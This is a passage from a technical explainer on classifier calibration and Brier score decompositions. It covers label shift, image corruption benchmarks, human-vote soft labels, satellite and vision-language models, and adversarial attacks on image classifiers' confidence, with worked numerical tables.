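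A classifier can have zero adjustment loss and still be miscalibrated. The bold forecaster from earlier, which answered "yes" or "no" with 95% confidence and was right 85% of the time, has an average forecast of 50% on balanced data, which matches the class proportions because its overconfidence on the two sides cancels. Adjustment loss also differs from the uncertainty term, although both involve class proportions. Prati and Johari note that Kull and Flach's decomposition complements Murphy's three terms but is not identical to them.

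This kind of shift is known as label shift. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) explains that it assumes the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same. A fall in the number of positives is therefore not enough to establish label shift. The assumption makes sense when a disease produces symptoms. In weather forecasting, however, today's conditions produce tomorrow's rain, so a dry season is a change in the mix of conditions. An ideal rain forecaster would stay calibrated through the dry season, but the screening model would not stay calibrated after label shift, even if 20% had been the best possible forecast at the old clinic. Its "no clear sign of illness" result now corresponds to a different probability of illness.

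### A new relation between input and label

Consider an ideal classifier for the old data, one that forecasts the true probability $q$ of every input. If the true probability changes to $q'$, Kull and Flach's split into distance from the truth and irreducible loss gives a new expected score of

$$\mathbb{E}[(q - q')^2] + \mathbb{E}[q'(1-q')],$$

averaged over the new inputs. Even this classifier has to pay the mean squared gap between the old and new probabilities.

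Suppose half of a bank's loan applications had a 20% chance of a "risky" label and half had a 60% chance. A stricter definition then raises these chances to 35% and 75%. The score of a classifier that was ideal under the old definition rises from 0.20 to 0.23. Its forecasts are now 15 percentage points too low, which accounts for 0.0225 of the new score, and the rest is irreducible.

Shift can also open a gap between a model's score and the best achievable score without changing the calibration term. For example, a model might forecast 0.7 for a set of inputs that all have a true probability of 0.7. If shift raises that probability to 0.9 for half of them and lowers it to 0.5 for the other half, the event still happens 70% of the time, so the calibration term stays at zero and the Brier score stays at 0.21. A retrained model could now score 0.17, but this can't be detected from the forecasts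 and outcomes alone, because the entire loss of 0.04 is grouping loss.

Real shifts often combine several changes. Podkopaev and Ramdas give the example of an epidemic, which changes how many people have a disease, while mutations and partly effective vaccines change its symptoms. Such a shift is neither pure covariate shift nor pure label shift. Afrin and Shihab treat covariate shift and label shift as separate hypotheses to test. They also consider reweighting methods, which count old cases more or less heavily to imitate the new data. If one such method fails, they do not conclude from that alone that the relation between input and label has changed, because the failure could equally come from badly estimated weights.

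Podkopaev and Ramdas propose a method that raises an alarm only when labelled new cases show with high confidence that the loss has increased by more than a chosen tolerance. The alarm does not show whether calibration or refinement is responsible for the increase. The method's guarantee requires a bounded loss, so it covers the Brier score but not ordinary log loss.

### Noise that destroys information

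In the 100 predictions used earlier, the classifier was 80% accurate on the 60 cases with confidence 0.9 and 60% accurate on the 40 cases with confidence 0.6. If noise reduces those accuracies to 50% and 40% while the confidences stay the same, the top-label Brier score changes as follows.

| | Clean | Noisy, old confidence | Noisy, honest confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration | 0.006 | 0.112 | 0 |
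| Refinement | 0.192 | 0.246 | 0.246 |
| Top-label Brier score | 0.198 | 0.358 | 0.246 |

Two thirds of the 0.160 increase comes from calibration. A classifier that reported confidences of 0.5 and 0.4 would avoid that part of the increase, but it would still score 0.246 because lowering confidence doesn't correct any wrong predictions.

The decomposition does not imply that confidence stays at its old level. Training rewards suitable confidence on the training images but does not directly constrain the outputs for noisy ones. A network's confidence may fall more slowly than its accuracy, at the same rate or faster, and only measurement can show which.

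Noise that is unrelated to the label can't add information about it, so the best expected score any classifier could reach, measured over the whole probability vector, stays the same or gets worse. But a rise in one network's refinement term doesn't prove that the information is gone, since the network may be failing to use what remains. When Podkopaev and Ramdas tested a small network on distorted handwritten digits, the only distortion that consistently did serious harm was shifting and slightly transforming the digit, which is arguably the mildest of those they tried to the human eye. A network trained on shifted digits could probably recover most of that loss, but no training could restore a digit that noise has completely covered.

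### The limits with ten classes

Suppose there are ten equally common classes, as in CIFAR-10, and the score is Brier's original sum. Uniform guessing, which gives every class 10%, scores 0.9 however the images change. A classifier that is always fully confident scores 2 on each error and 0 otherwise, so its average score at accuracy $a$ is $2(1-a)$. It does worse than uniform guessing once its accuracy drops below 55%, and at chance accuracy it scores 1.8.

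Corrupting every image in a balanced test set leaves the class proportions alone. The uncertainty term therefore stays at 0.9 at every severity, and the decomposition becomes

$$\text{calibration} = \text{BS} - 0.9 + \text{resolution}.$$

Resolution can't be negative, so any amount by which the Brier score exceeds the test set's uncertainty term (0.9 here) must be miscalibration. As Gruber notes, the Brier score is also an upper bound on the calibration term. A score of 1.2 therefore places the calibration term between 0.3 and 1.2, without any binning.

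A classifier can score below 0.9 and still be seriously miscalibrated. For example, a fully confident classifier with 60% accuracy scores 0.8, but its calibration term is at least 0.178. The corresponding threshold for log loss is $\log 10$ (about 2.30), the score of uniform guessing.

The next table compares full confidence with calibrated confidence, in which the classifier gives its chosen class a probability equal to its accuracy and divides the rest equally among the other classes. The comparison assumes that the classifier's errors are spread evenly over the nine wrong classes.

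| Accuracy | Full confidence, summed score | Honest, summed score | Full confidence, top-label score | Honest, top-label score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.200 | 0.189 | 0.100 | 0.090 |
| 80% | 0.400 | 0.356 | 0.200 | 0.160 |
| 55% | 0.900 | 0.675 | 0.450 | 0.248 |
| 30% | 1.400 | 0.856 | 0.700 | 0.210 |
| 10% | 1.800 | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.090 |

The top-label scores in the last column can mislead because they measure only how well a classifier's confidence predicts whether it is right. A classifier that is nearly always wrong can therefore score well if its confidence is also very low. Uniform guessing scores 0.09, which is better than the 0.16 of a calibrated classifier that is right 80% of the time and the same as one that is right 90% of the time. With 1,000 classes, uniform guessing would score about 0.001.

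At confidence $c$ and accuracy $a$, the expected top-label score is

$$(c-a)^2 + a(1-a) = c^2 + a(1-2c).$$

At a confidence of 0.9, every ten-point loss of accuracy adds 0.08 to the top-label score. At a confidence of 0.5, the score is 0.25 whatever the accuracy, and below 0.5, a loss of accuracy improves the score. On heavily corrupted images, where confidence may well fall below 0.5, the top-label score can therefore improve as accuracy falls. It should be reported with accuracy or replaced by the summed score.

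This formula probably explains Podkopaev and Ramdas's result for label shift. They compared half the summed score, the top-label score and a "true-class" score, $(1-p_y)^2$, which uses only the probability given to the correct class. Their data had four overlapping classes, with points scattered around the corners of a square. They drew old and new class proportions at random and applied the ideal classifier for the old proportions to the new data. Overall, the three scores rose by similar percentages, but the top-label score hardly rose in the middle of the square, where all four classes overlap. Confidence there should often be fairly close to one half, where the top-label score is least sensitive to accuracy.

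The true-class score is a poor substitute because it is not proper for more than two classes. If the true probabilities are (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), forecasting those probabilities gives an expected penalty of 0.400, while the exaggerated forecast (0.61, 0.36, 0.03) gives only 0.387.

### What is the right label for a blurred photograph?

Corruption benchmarks keep the label of the clean photograph, even when people would hesitate over the distorted version. A forecast with the right amount of doubt still gets the best average proper score, even though each label names only one class. Suppose 100 blurred photographs look alike, and 60 of them originally showed cats and 40 showed dogs. Against the clean labels, a forecast of 60% cat and 40% dog has an average Brier score of 0.48, summed over both classes, while a forecast of 100% cat has a worse score of 0.80.

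However, the right amount of doubt may differ from the amount people feel. If 90% of people would call these blurs cats, a forecast of 90% would match their votes but score 0.66 against the clean labels.

People dispute the labels of artificial images. In *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026) asked 480 people to relabel subsets of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and of a synthetic collection in which a network had blended two digits into one image. About six annotators saw each image and answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" for every digit. Annotators disagreed on about 40% of the MNIST images and 81% of the blends. The most popular label differed from the original for about 3% of the MNIST images and 33% of the blends, whose original labels came from a model. The label of a corrupted photograph, by contrast,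 comes from a picture that was clear before the distortion.

Several other papers from 2026 calibrate against the distribution of people's votes. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Tao, Luo and colleagues, 2026) includes an experiment with three clusters of points, where labels in the middle cluster split 70 to 30. A majority vote gives every point in that cluster the same label. Fitting a temperature to the majority labels lowered ECE from 3.25% to 1.11% when measured against those labels, but raised it from 6.26% to 9.64% when measured against labels drawn from the true split. The fit made the model more confident about points on which only 70% of labels agree.

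Tao and colleagues also used real votes. CIFAR-10H has about 51 votes for each CIFAR-10 test image, and ChaosNLI has 100 judgments for each pair of sentences on whether one follows from the other. The table gives ECE measured against labels drawn from those votes.

| Temperature fitted to | CIFAR-10H, ResNet-50 | ChaosNLI, RoBERTa-Large |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original model) | 4.97% | 27.79% |
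| Majority labels | 4.29% | 10.55% |
| All votes | 1.51% | 3.22% |
| One random vote per item | 1.45% | 2.82% |

Majority labels helped in both of these cases, unlike in the cluster experiment, because the original models were overconfident even when measured against majority labels. Using one random vote per item worked about as well as using every vote. This fits the cats and dogs example, where single labels were enough to reward a 60% forecast.

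The same gap looks much smaller on the Brier scale when people mostly agree. Dogah (2026), in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, compared temperatures fitted to single labels with temperatures fitted to the votes. Using single labels worsened the Brier score against the votes by only 0.002 to 0.003 for three networks on CIFAR-10H, but by 0.045 to 0.134 for language models on ChaosNLI. The small figures don't conflict with Tao and colleagues' results, since a four-point gap in confidence becomes 0.0016 when squared. The largest differences came from a part of ChaosNLI where the models were only 50–53% accurate. Dogah calls this near chance, although guessing uniformly among three answers would be right a third of the time, and draws no conclusion from that part about the effect of model size.

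Votes are a noisy target when there are few of them. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026), a study of how severe people judge cyberbullying comments to be, used five labels per comment and notes that even a model that correctly predicted how all annotators would split could not exactly match the split among five. If the full pool splits 70 to 30, the squared distance between that split and the split of five random votes averages 0.084. With 51 votes, it averages 0.008.

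A more basic objection is that disagreement among annotators may be error. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) assumes that each case has one correct label and that annotators sometimes get it wrong. On that assumption, recalibrating a model towards the annotators' agreement can make it less calibrated for the correct labels.

This second view fits corrupted photographs better, because the class of the original picture is known and a network may detect traces of it that people miss. Clean labels are therefore the right target for a classifier meant to identify the object. A system meant to predict what people would say needs votes on the corrupted images themselves, which CIFAR-10H lacks because its annotators saw the undistorted photographs.

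## What happens as noise and corruption increase?

Accuracy and the Brier score nearly always get worse as images become noisier or blurrier. Calibration is less predictable. Older networks become more overconfident as severity rises, while some recent ones are underconfident on clean images and better calibrated on damaged ones. Brier scores in this section again use Brier's original sum over the classes, unless stated otherwise.

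### The 2019 benchmark

The usual reference point is still the 2019 comparison by Ovadia and colleagues, who trained networks on clean data and tested them on increasingly distorted copies of the test set. They rotated the handwritten digits of MNIST or shifted them sideways. For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, they applied 16 kinds of corruption at five severities, which gives 80 corrupted copies of each test set. They used residual networks with 20 layers for CIFAR-10 and 50 for ImageNet, which are small by current standards.

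The study compared seven ways of producing probabilities. The baseline was a single network, and temperature scaling rescaled its outputs with a number fitted on clean validation data. A deep ensemble averaged the predictions of ten separately trained networks. Monte Carlo dropout averaged predictions from many passes through one network, with random parts switched off in each pass. Stochastic variational inference learned a range of plausible values for each weight and averaged predictions over draws from those ranges. The last two methods applied dropout or variational inference only to the last layer, which takes less computation.

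The table gives medians over all the corrupted copies. Full variational inference has no ImageNet figures because it was hard to get working on a dataset that large.

| Method | CIFAR-10: Brier score | CIFAR-10: ECE | ImageNet: Brier score | ImageNet: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.425 | 0.127 | 0.733 | 0.102 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.392 | 0.049 | 0.726 | 0.072 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.299 | 0.037 | 0.667 | 0.032 |
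| Dropout | 0.349 | 0.034 | 0.754 | 0.043 |
| Variational inference | 0.363 | 0.064 | – | – |
| Last-layer dropout | 0.416 | 0.136 | 0.723 | 0.071 |
| Last-layer variational inference | 0.431 | 0.135 | 0.766 | 0.106 |

The ensemble had the best median Brier score on both datasets, and calibration probably explains only a small part of its lead. On CIFAR-10, its ECE was 0.012 lower than that of the temperature-scaled network, but its Brier score was 0.093 lower. Most of that difference is probably due to better refinement. The extra computing power of ten networks doesn't explain the result by itself, since single networks with twice as many filters did no better than the originals under medium or strong corruption.

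These medians mix mild and severe corruption, which the quartiles partly separate. On CIFAR-10, the ECE of the temperature-scaled network was 0.022 at the lower quartile and 0.180 at the upper one, while the ensemble's was 0.031 and 0.110. The temperature-scaled network was therefore slightly better calibrated than the ensemble on the easier copies and much worse on the harder ones.

Temperature scaling does not alter the refinement term of the full forecast, so any change it makes to the summed Brier score is a change in calibration. It lowered the single network's CIFAR-10 score by 0.016 at the lower quartile, 0.033 at the median and 0.077 at the upper quartile. The fixed temperature removed more miscalibration from the harder copies than from the easier ones, but far more also remained on the harder copies, because the network's overconfidence on them was greater than a temperature fitted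 to clean images could correct.

The variational network had the lowest accuracy on undistorted MNIST digits but by far the best Brier score on heavily distorted ones, because it was less confident. Its advantage did not carry over to the larger problems, and Ovadia and colleagues warn against generalising from the MNIST ranking.

### Lower ECE, worse Brier score

On ImageNet, dropout cut the single network's median ECE from 0.102 to 0.043 but raised its median Brier score from 0.733 to 0.754. ECE also fell and the Brier score rose at both quartiles. Median log loss rose too, from 2.912 to 3.046. If dropout lowered the calibration term along with ECE, it must have raised the refinement term by more. In that case, its probabilities were closer to the observed frequencies but separated the images less well.

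Similarly, on CIFAR-10, variational inference had a higher median ECE than temperature scaling (0.064 against 0.049) but a lower Brier score (0.363 against 0.392).

Besides the mismatch noted earlier between its Brier formula and its reported scores, the paper lists the log-loss quartiles for CIFAR-10 in reverse. The row labelled as the 25th percentile has the highest values (2.356 for the single network) and the row labelled as the 75th has the lowest (0.578), whereas the ImageNet table runs from low to high. The reversal doesn't affect the medians.

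### Which part of the score gets worse?

Ovadia and colleagues also plotted the components of the Brier score. The clearest case is Criteo, a set of 37 million online advertisements used to predict whether a user will click. Each example has 26 categorical features, which might include codes for the site or device. To simulate shift, they replaced each of these features with a random value with a fixed probability, which they raised in steps.

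Most of the deterioration on Criteo came from the calibration term, and the total scores support this. About a quarter of the examples are clicks, so a constant forecast of 25% scores about $2 \times 0.25 \times 0.75 = 0.375$ at every level of shift. The single network scored 0.385 at the median and 0.409 at the upper quartile, so it did worse than the constant forecast on at least half of the shifted sets. At least about 0.03 of the upper-quartile score must therefore come from miscalibration.

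Temperature scaling worsened both metrics here, raising the median Brier score to 0.391 and the median ECE from 0.097 to 0.113. The ensemble lost resolution faster than any other method but had the lowest calibration term over most of the range. Its median Brier score was 0.366. Its median ECE of 0.100 was slightly higher than the single network's, so ECE did not reflect the improvement in Brier score. Dropout had a better Brier score than the ensemble once more than 60% of the feature values were random.

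For ensembles of various sizes on Gaussian-blurred images from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the calibration term was much smaller than the total score or the resolution. Blur mainly reduced these models' ability to tell classes apart. The exact size of the calibration term depends on how one groups the forecasts, but the contrast with Criteo is large enough to show that no one component dominates under every kind of shift.

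### Larger and more recent image models

*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) repeated the ImageNet-C test on newer architectures, including Vision Transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, and MLP-Mixer, which uses neither convolutions nor attention. Accuracy and calibration generally got worse with severity, as in 2019. But calibration declined more slowly in these two families than in the others, both before and after temperature scaling.

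Larger models in a family tended to be slightly worse calibrated than smaller ones on clean images, but in most families they were better calibrated under strong corruption. In some families, calibration declined so slowly as corruption increased that Minderer and colleagues expect the loss of accuracy to matter more in practice.

Ovadia and colleagues found in 2019 that good calibration on clean data did not usually carry over to shifted data. In 2021, however, Minderer and colleagues found that the best-calibrated architectures on ImageNet were also among the best calibrated on several other test sets, including drawings and photographs chosen to be difficult. Both findings can be right, because the 2019 study mostly compared methods applied to the same architecture, while the 2021 study compared architectures as different as AlexNet and the Vision Transformer.

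Minderer and colleagues report ECE first, but they also give Brier scores and log loss. These scores follow accuracy so closely that the paper fits a straight line relating each of them to classification error across the models, then examines the residuals. The ranking of the model families stays much the same, which supports the main result. However, the residual of a Brier score is not its calibration term, because even perfectly calibrated models do not lie on a straight line. In the earlier ten-class table, calibrated classifiers with error rates of 10%, 45% and 90% had Brier scores of 0.189, 0.675 and 0.900. A line through the first and last predicts 0.500 for the middle classifier, so it would look miscalibrated by 0.175.

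In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) compared three newer networks with extensive pretraining (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA) with three older ones (a ResNet, a Vision Transformer and a Swin Transformer). On clean ImageNet images, the newer networks were underconfident. ConvNeXt was more accurate than the Vision Transformer (86.2% versus 81.8%) but had a higher ECE (0.094 versus 0.038). Averaged over 19 corruptions, ECE rose with severity for the older networks but fell for the newer ones.

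For example, suppose a network gives every prediction the same confidence, and corruption lowers its accuracy faster than its confidence.

| Images | Accuracy | Confidence | ECE | Top-label Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 86% | 77% | 0.09 | 0.129 |
| Moderately corrupted | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.240 |
| Heavily corrupted | 40% | 50% | 0.10 | 0.250 |

In the middle row, calibration is perfect only because two errors cancel, and the Brier score has nearly doubled. The earlier results for ConvNeXt Large on snowy images show much the same pattern.

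Minderer and colleagues saw this pattern in 2021 in a family of EfficientNets trained with label smoothing, and argued that such models are biased towards a particular amount of shift rather than better calibrated in general. After temperature scaling removed that bias on clean images, calibration error rose with severity in every family. The 2025 results fit this explanation. For EVA, temperature scaling raised ECE by 0.018 at severity 4 and by 0.034 at severity 5. Even so, a ConvNeXt without recalibration does give confidences closer to its accuracy on corrupted images, and Hekler and colleagues recommend it for that reason.

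The improvement also depends on the training data. When Hekler and colleagues adapted four of the architectures to photographs of skin lesions and applied 15 corruptions, ECE rose along with classification error for all four, including ConvNeXt and BEiT. They conclude that the earlier robustness came from pretraining on huge numbers of similar images rather than from the architecture.

### Satellite images under cloud, noise and blur

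*Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, August 2026) gives some of the most detailed recent figures by severity of corruption. The study tested 16 encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of numerical features. Eight were trained on satellite or aerial images, seven on ordinary photographs, and one baseline used random filters. The researchers kept every encoder fixed and trained only a linear classifier on its features. They then added artificial cloud and shadow, sensor noise or motion blur to the images in four classification datasets.

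On clean images, the two groups of trained encoders had almost the same accuracy and ECE. Under corruption, the satellite group was worse calibrated in every condition. The table shows each group's average ECE.

| Corruption | Encoders trained on | Clean | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud | Satellite images | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| Cloud | Ordinary photographs | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.39 |
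| Sensor noise | Satellite images | 0.03 | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Sensor noise | Ordinary photographs | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Motion blur | Satellite images | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.33 |
| Motion blur | Ordinary photographs | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.19 |

Average accuracy across all 16 encoders fell from 84% on clean images to 34% at cloud severity 3 and 15% at severity 5. The average ECE at severity 5 was about 0.50, and nearly all the encoders were overconfident, so their average confidence must still have been around 65%. Confidence therefore fell by roughly 20 percentage points, while accuracy fell by almost 70.

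The confidences also became less useful for spotting errors. On clean images, discarding the least confident 10% of predictions raised the accuracy of the rest. That gain shrank towards zero as severity rose and turned slightly negative for some encoders. This is a loss of resolution, which ECE does not measure.

Lehmann and colleagues suggest that the two groups differed because the satellite encoders' features changed less when the images were damaged. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the features of clean and damaged images scored about 0.82 for the satellite group and 0.61 for the others. If the features barely change, the classifier gets no signal to lower its confidence. The evidence is only a correlation, and the groups also differ in architecture, size and training recipe. One satellite encoder, Panopticon, had stable features but made the fewest confident errors of this kind.

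The ranking of the encoders also changed. Kendall's τ measures agreement between two rankings as the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. Between clean images and cloud severity 3, τ was 0.39 for accuracy and only 0.07 for ECE. About 70% of pairs therefore kept their order on accuracy, but only about 54% did on ECE, close to the 50% expected by chance. The ECE rankings at severities 3 and 5 agreed much better, with a τ of 0.72.

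Part of the instability may come from the clean ranking itself. Eight of the 16 clean ECEs were between 0.020 and 0.030, and three of the four test sets had only about 1,000 images, so chance probably decided much of the order among those eight. Either way, a buyer who picks the encoder with the lowest clean ECE learns little about how it will behave under cloud.

Temperature scaling, fitted on 400 clean images per dataset, left calibration under cloud almost unchanged. At severity 3, average ECE rose from 0.400 to 0.403 for the satellite encoders and from 0.241 to 0.251 for the encoders trained on ordinary photographs. Swin-Tiny, the best-calibrated encoder under cloud before scaling, had the largest increase, 0.069. An ensemble of five linear classifiers lowered ECE at severity 3 by about 0.02 on average. Replacing the linear classifier with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that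 includes uncertainty estimates in its predictions, roughly halved ECE under heavy cloud but tripled it on clean images, from about 0.036 to 0.108.

At high severity, temperature scaling improved log loss but worsened ECE and the Brier score. The published changes at cloud severity 5 average to a fall of 0.31 in log loss and increases of 0.010 in ECE and 0.006 in the Brier score. Here too, the changes in both proper scores come from calibration alone.

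Most of the disagreement comes from one encoder, Prithvi-v2-300. Its log loss fell by 4.9, while the average log loss of the other 15 fell by less than 0.01. Its ECE and Brier score also improved, and ECE and log loss moved in the same direction for 13 of the 16 encoders. Because log loss has no upper limit, reducing one encoder's extreme confidence outweighed slightly worse results for many others.

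### Vision-language models

Researchers have run many corruption tests on models that combine images and text, but Brier scores and log loss by corruption severity are hard to find. The available results use other measures.

*CAMA* (2026) proposes a way to adapt CLIP, a model that classifies a picture by comparing it with the names of the classes. The paper reports that adding Gaussian noise to CIFAR-10 images concentrated CLIP's predictions on one class, and that the effect grew with the severity of the noise. In a balanced test set, this can produce a large calibration term that is visible from the average forecast alone. If the average forecast gave 46% to one class and 6% to each of the other nine, when each class made up 10% of the images, the adjustment loss would be $0.36^2 + 9 \times 0.04^2 = 0.144$.

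Sui, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, tested 13 models on multiple-choice questions about images, using 19 types of image corruption at five severities. Mild corruption sometimes raised accuracy while making the probabilities over the answer options worse. They measured the probabilities with a score of their own, so the results can't be compared with the Brier scores above. They also chose questions on which corruption changes the models' predictions, so the effect may be smaller on an ordinary test set.

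Small samples are another obstacle. *Know What You do Not Know* (2025) prompted three models, including the now outdated GPT-4V, for their confidence in words or numbers when answering questions about corrupted images. Their stated confidence was nearly always high, which left few cases in the lower bins. Reliability diagrams for a single severity were so noisy that the paper combined all five severities for each corruption, which hides any trend across severities.

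### What a severity level means

The type of corruption can matter more than its severity. In *VLM-RobustBench* (2026), low-severity glass blur lowered the accuracy of nine vision-language models on one benchmark by an average of 8.1 percentage points, while a strong reduction in brightness lowered it by only 1.6. Averages over corruptions at a given severity therefore combine very different conditions, so two studies that use different corruptions can get different curves for the same model.

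Severity levels can also differ between datasets. Lehmann and colleagues adjusted the thickness of their clouds to each satellite sensor, and the same motion blur covers a different distance on the ground when the resolution changes. Plotting calibration against accuracy instead of severity avoids some of these problems. Minderer and colleagues did this for each model family and found that ECE rose regularly with classification error, close to a power law for some families.

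Artificial damage may also be a poor guide to natural changes. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models on eight tasks with real shifts, such as a new hospital scanner or a different region. Classifiers fine-tuned from large pretrained models were consistently better calibrated than those trained from scratch, on both familiar and shifted data. This doesn't contradict the satellite results, because both groups of trained encoders there were pretrained and neither was fine-tuned.

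### How often do studies publish the components?

Few corruption studies report the components of the Brier score separately. Among those discussed here, only Ovadia and colleagues show calibration and resolution at every severity, and they give plots but no table of values. Perez-Lebel and colleagues give numbers for the calibration term and grouping loss, but for ImageNet-C only at the highest severity. Minderer and colleagues report total scores. Hekler and colleagues report ECE by severity, as do Lehmann and colleagues, who report only changes in the Brier score.

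There seems to be no count for machine learning as a whole, but Lehmann and colleagues checked 152 papers that present models for satellite and other geographic data. None reported a Brier score, ECE or a reliability diagram, let alone the components.

When a paper reports only ECE and the total Brier score, the square of ECE still gives a minimum for the calibration term, apart from sampling noise. The satellite encoders' ECE of 0.74 under the strongest sensor noise implies a calibration term of at least 0.55. For the single CIFAR-10 network of 2019, the upper-quartile ECE of 0.288 implies a term of at least 0.083. The total score on those copies was probably near its upper quartile of 0.747. The network's true calibration term could be considerably higher, because ECE ignores the probabilities of the nine classes that the network didn't predict.

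## What happens when the perturbation is adversarial?

Some adversarial perturbations change the predicted class. Others change only the confidence, so accuracy stays the same while the Brier score gets worse. Brier scores in this section are top-label scores unless stated otherwise.

### Attacks on the class and attacks on confidence

An attacker has to push an input across the boundary between two classes to change the predicted class. Just past the boundary, the two classes have nearly equal probabilities, so the classifier may be very unsure, as Galil and El-Yaniv (2021) note in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*. An attacker who pushes further can make it confident in the wrong class. With two classes, the Brier score of a wrong prediction is 0.26 at a confidence of 0.51 and 0.98 at a confidence of 0.99.

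An attack on confidence moves the input towards or away from the decision boundary without crossing it. The table shows four hypothetical attacks on the 100 predictions used earlier. Of the 100, 60 had a confidence of 0.9 and 40 had a confidence of 0.6, and 72 of the 100 were right.

| Attack | Accuracy | Calibration | Uncertainty | Resolution | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 0.006 | 0.202 | 0.010 | 0.198 | 0.06 |
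| 52 right predictions become wrong, all confidences become 0.9 | 20% | 0.490 | 0.160 | 0 | 0.650 | 0.70 |
| All confidences rise to 0.99 | 72% | 0.073 | 0.202 | 0 | 0.275 | 0.27 |
| All confidences become 0.5 | 72% | 0.048 | 0.202 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.22 |
| Right predictions fall to 0.5, wrong ones rise to 0.95 | 72% | 0.433 | 0.202 | 0.202 | 0.433 | 0.63 |

Someone who monitors only accuracy would notice the first attack and miss the other three. The Brier score and ECE register all four. (The top-label score can improve if an attack on the class leaves confidence low enough, for the reasons given earlier.)

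Of the three attacks that leave accuracy unchanged, the last does the most damage, yet it raises resolution to its maximum. Every prediction at 0.5 is right and every prediction at 0.95 is wrong, so confidence separates right predictions from wrong ones perfectly, but in the wrong direction. This happens because the attack, unlike random noise, depends on the labels. CORP, which assumes that accuracy never falls as confidence rises, would pool all 100 predictions and give a calibration term of 0.231 and a resolution of zero. High resolution on attacked data is therefore a good sign only if the reliability diagram slopes upwards.

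### The first attack on confidence alone

Galil and El-Yaniv designed an attack whose goal matches the last row of the table. Their example is a lender that grants loans to the applicants its model is most sure will repay. An attacker could steer the lender towards applicants who will default, without changing the model's accuracy. Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, credit them with first identifying such attacks as a problem.

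Galil and El-Yaniv attacked five networks on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. The table gives the Brier score in its original form, summed over the classes. The attacker knows the network completely and can change each colour value by at most 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column shows what each network would score if it were completely certain of every prediction.

| Network | Accuracy, before and after | Brier score before | Brier score after | Score at full certainty |
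|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.0% | 0.336 | 0.718 | 0.480 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 77.7% | 0.322 | 0.815 | 0.447 |
| MobileNetV2 | 71.9% | 0.386 | 0.789 | 0.563 |
| DenseNet-161 | 77.2% | 0.326 | 0.680 | 0.457 |
| VGG-16 | 73.5% | 0.366 | 0.700 | 0.530 |

All five attacked networks scored far worse than they would have with full confidence in every prediction, because the attack also lowered their confidence in correct predictions. Almost all of EfficientNet-B0's most confident 20% of predictions were wrong. The uncertainty term stays at 0.999, so the increase in the score must come from a higher calibration term, a lower resolution term or both.

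An attacker who could see only ResNet-50's predicted classes, and used other networks as stand-ins for it, still raised the model's score to 0.656.

When the attacker knew the network, very small changes of at most 0.0005 raised the score of ResNet-50 from 0.336 to 0.562. This result needs some caution because ordinary image files store 256 levels per colour, in steps of about 0.004, so saving the picture would round the changes away. The attacker would have to alter the numbers after the system has loaded the picture.

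The attacker also has to know which predictions are right. Galil and El-Yaniv call this a weakness for large-scale attacks, though an attacker with an accurate model of their own could use its answers in place of the true labels. Raising or lowering every confidence score needs no labels, but it did much less harm in the imaginary example.

Ensembles were somewhat less affected by the attack than single networks, mainly when the perturbation was small. With the perturbation limited to 0.0005, an ensemble of ten ResNet-50s scored 0.425, against 0.562 for one network. At 0.005, the scores were 0.678 and 0.718. Averaging 30 dropout passes did not protect MobileNetV2 at the 0.005 limit, where it scored 0.800.

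### How far ECE can move

Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks*, extended the idea to four objectives, in which the attacker raises or lowers the probability of either the true class or the predicted class without changing the prediction. They tested a ResNet-50 on ImageNet and a smaller residual network on CIFAR-10, each with ordinary training and with adversarial training, which teaches a network to classify perturbed images correctly. They limited perturbations to 2/255 per colour value on ImageNet and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. Each bin held the same number of predictions.

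| Attack | ImageNet, ordinary | ImageNet, adversarial | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.70% | 9.03% | 3.06% | 20.69% |
| Lower the true class | 47.23% | 11.62% | 18.79% | 23.51% |
| Lower the predicted class | 25.17% | 13.54% | 11.87% | 25.59% |
| Raise the predicted class | 23.72% | 0.91% | 5.19% | 11.92% |
| Raise the true class | 1.06% | 7.36% | 2.49% | 21.84% |

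Lowering the true class's score did the most harm to the networks with standard training. This attack reduces confidence when the prediction is right and can increase it when the prediction is wrong, much like Galil and El-Yaniv's attack. The calibration term is at least 0.22, the square of the 47.23% ECE.

Obadinma and colleagues found changes of similar size in other models. They measured ECE and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov error on three image datasets. On CIFAR-100, their ResNet-50 was 88.1% accurate and had an ECE of 0.052. Lowering confidence on all predictions raised ECE to 0.540. Lowering it only on correct predictions and raising it on wrong ones brought ECE to 0.606, which implies a calibration term of at least 0.37. This second attack raised the ECE of a Vision Transformer with 93.5% accuracy from 0.064 to 0.616. Larger models usually took more queries to attack but weren't consistently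 safer.

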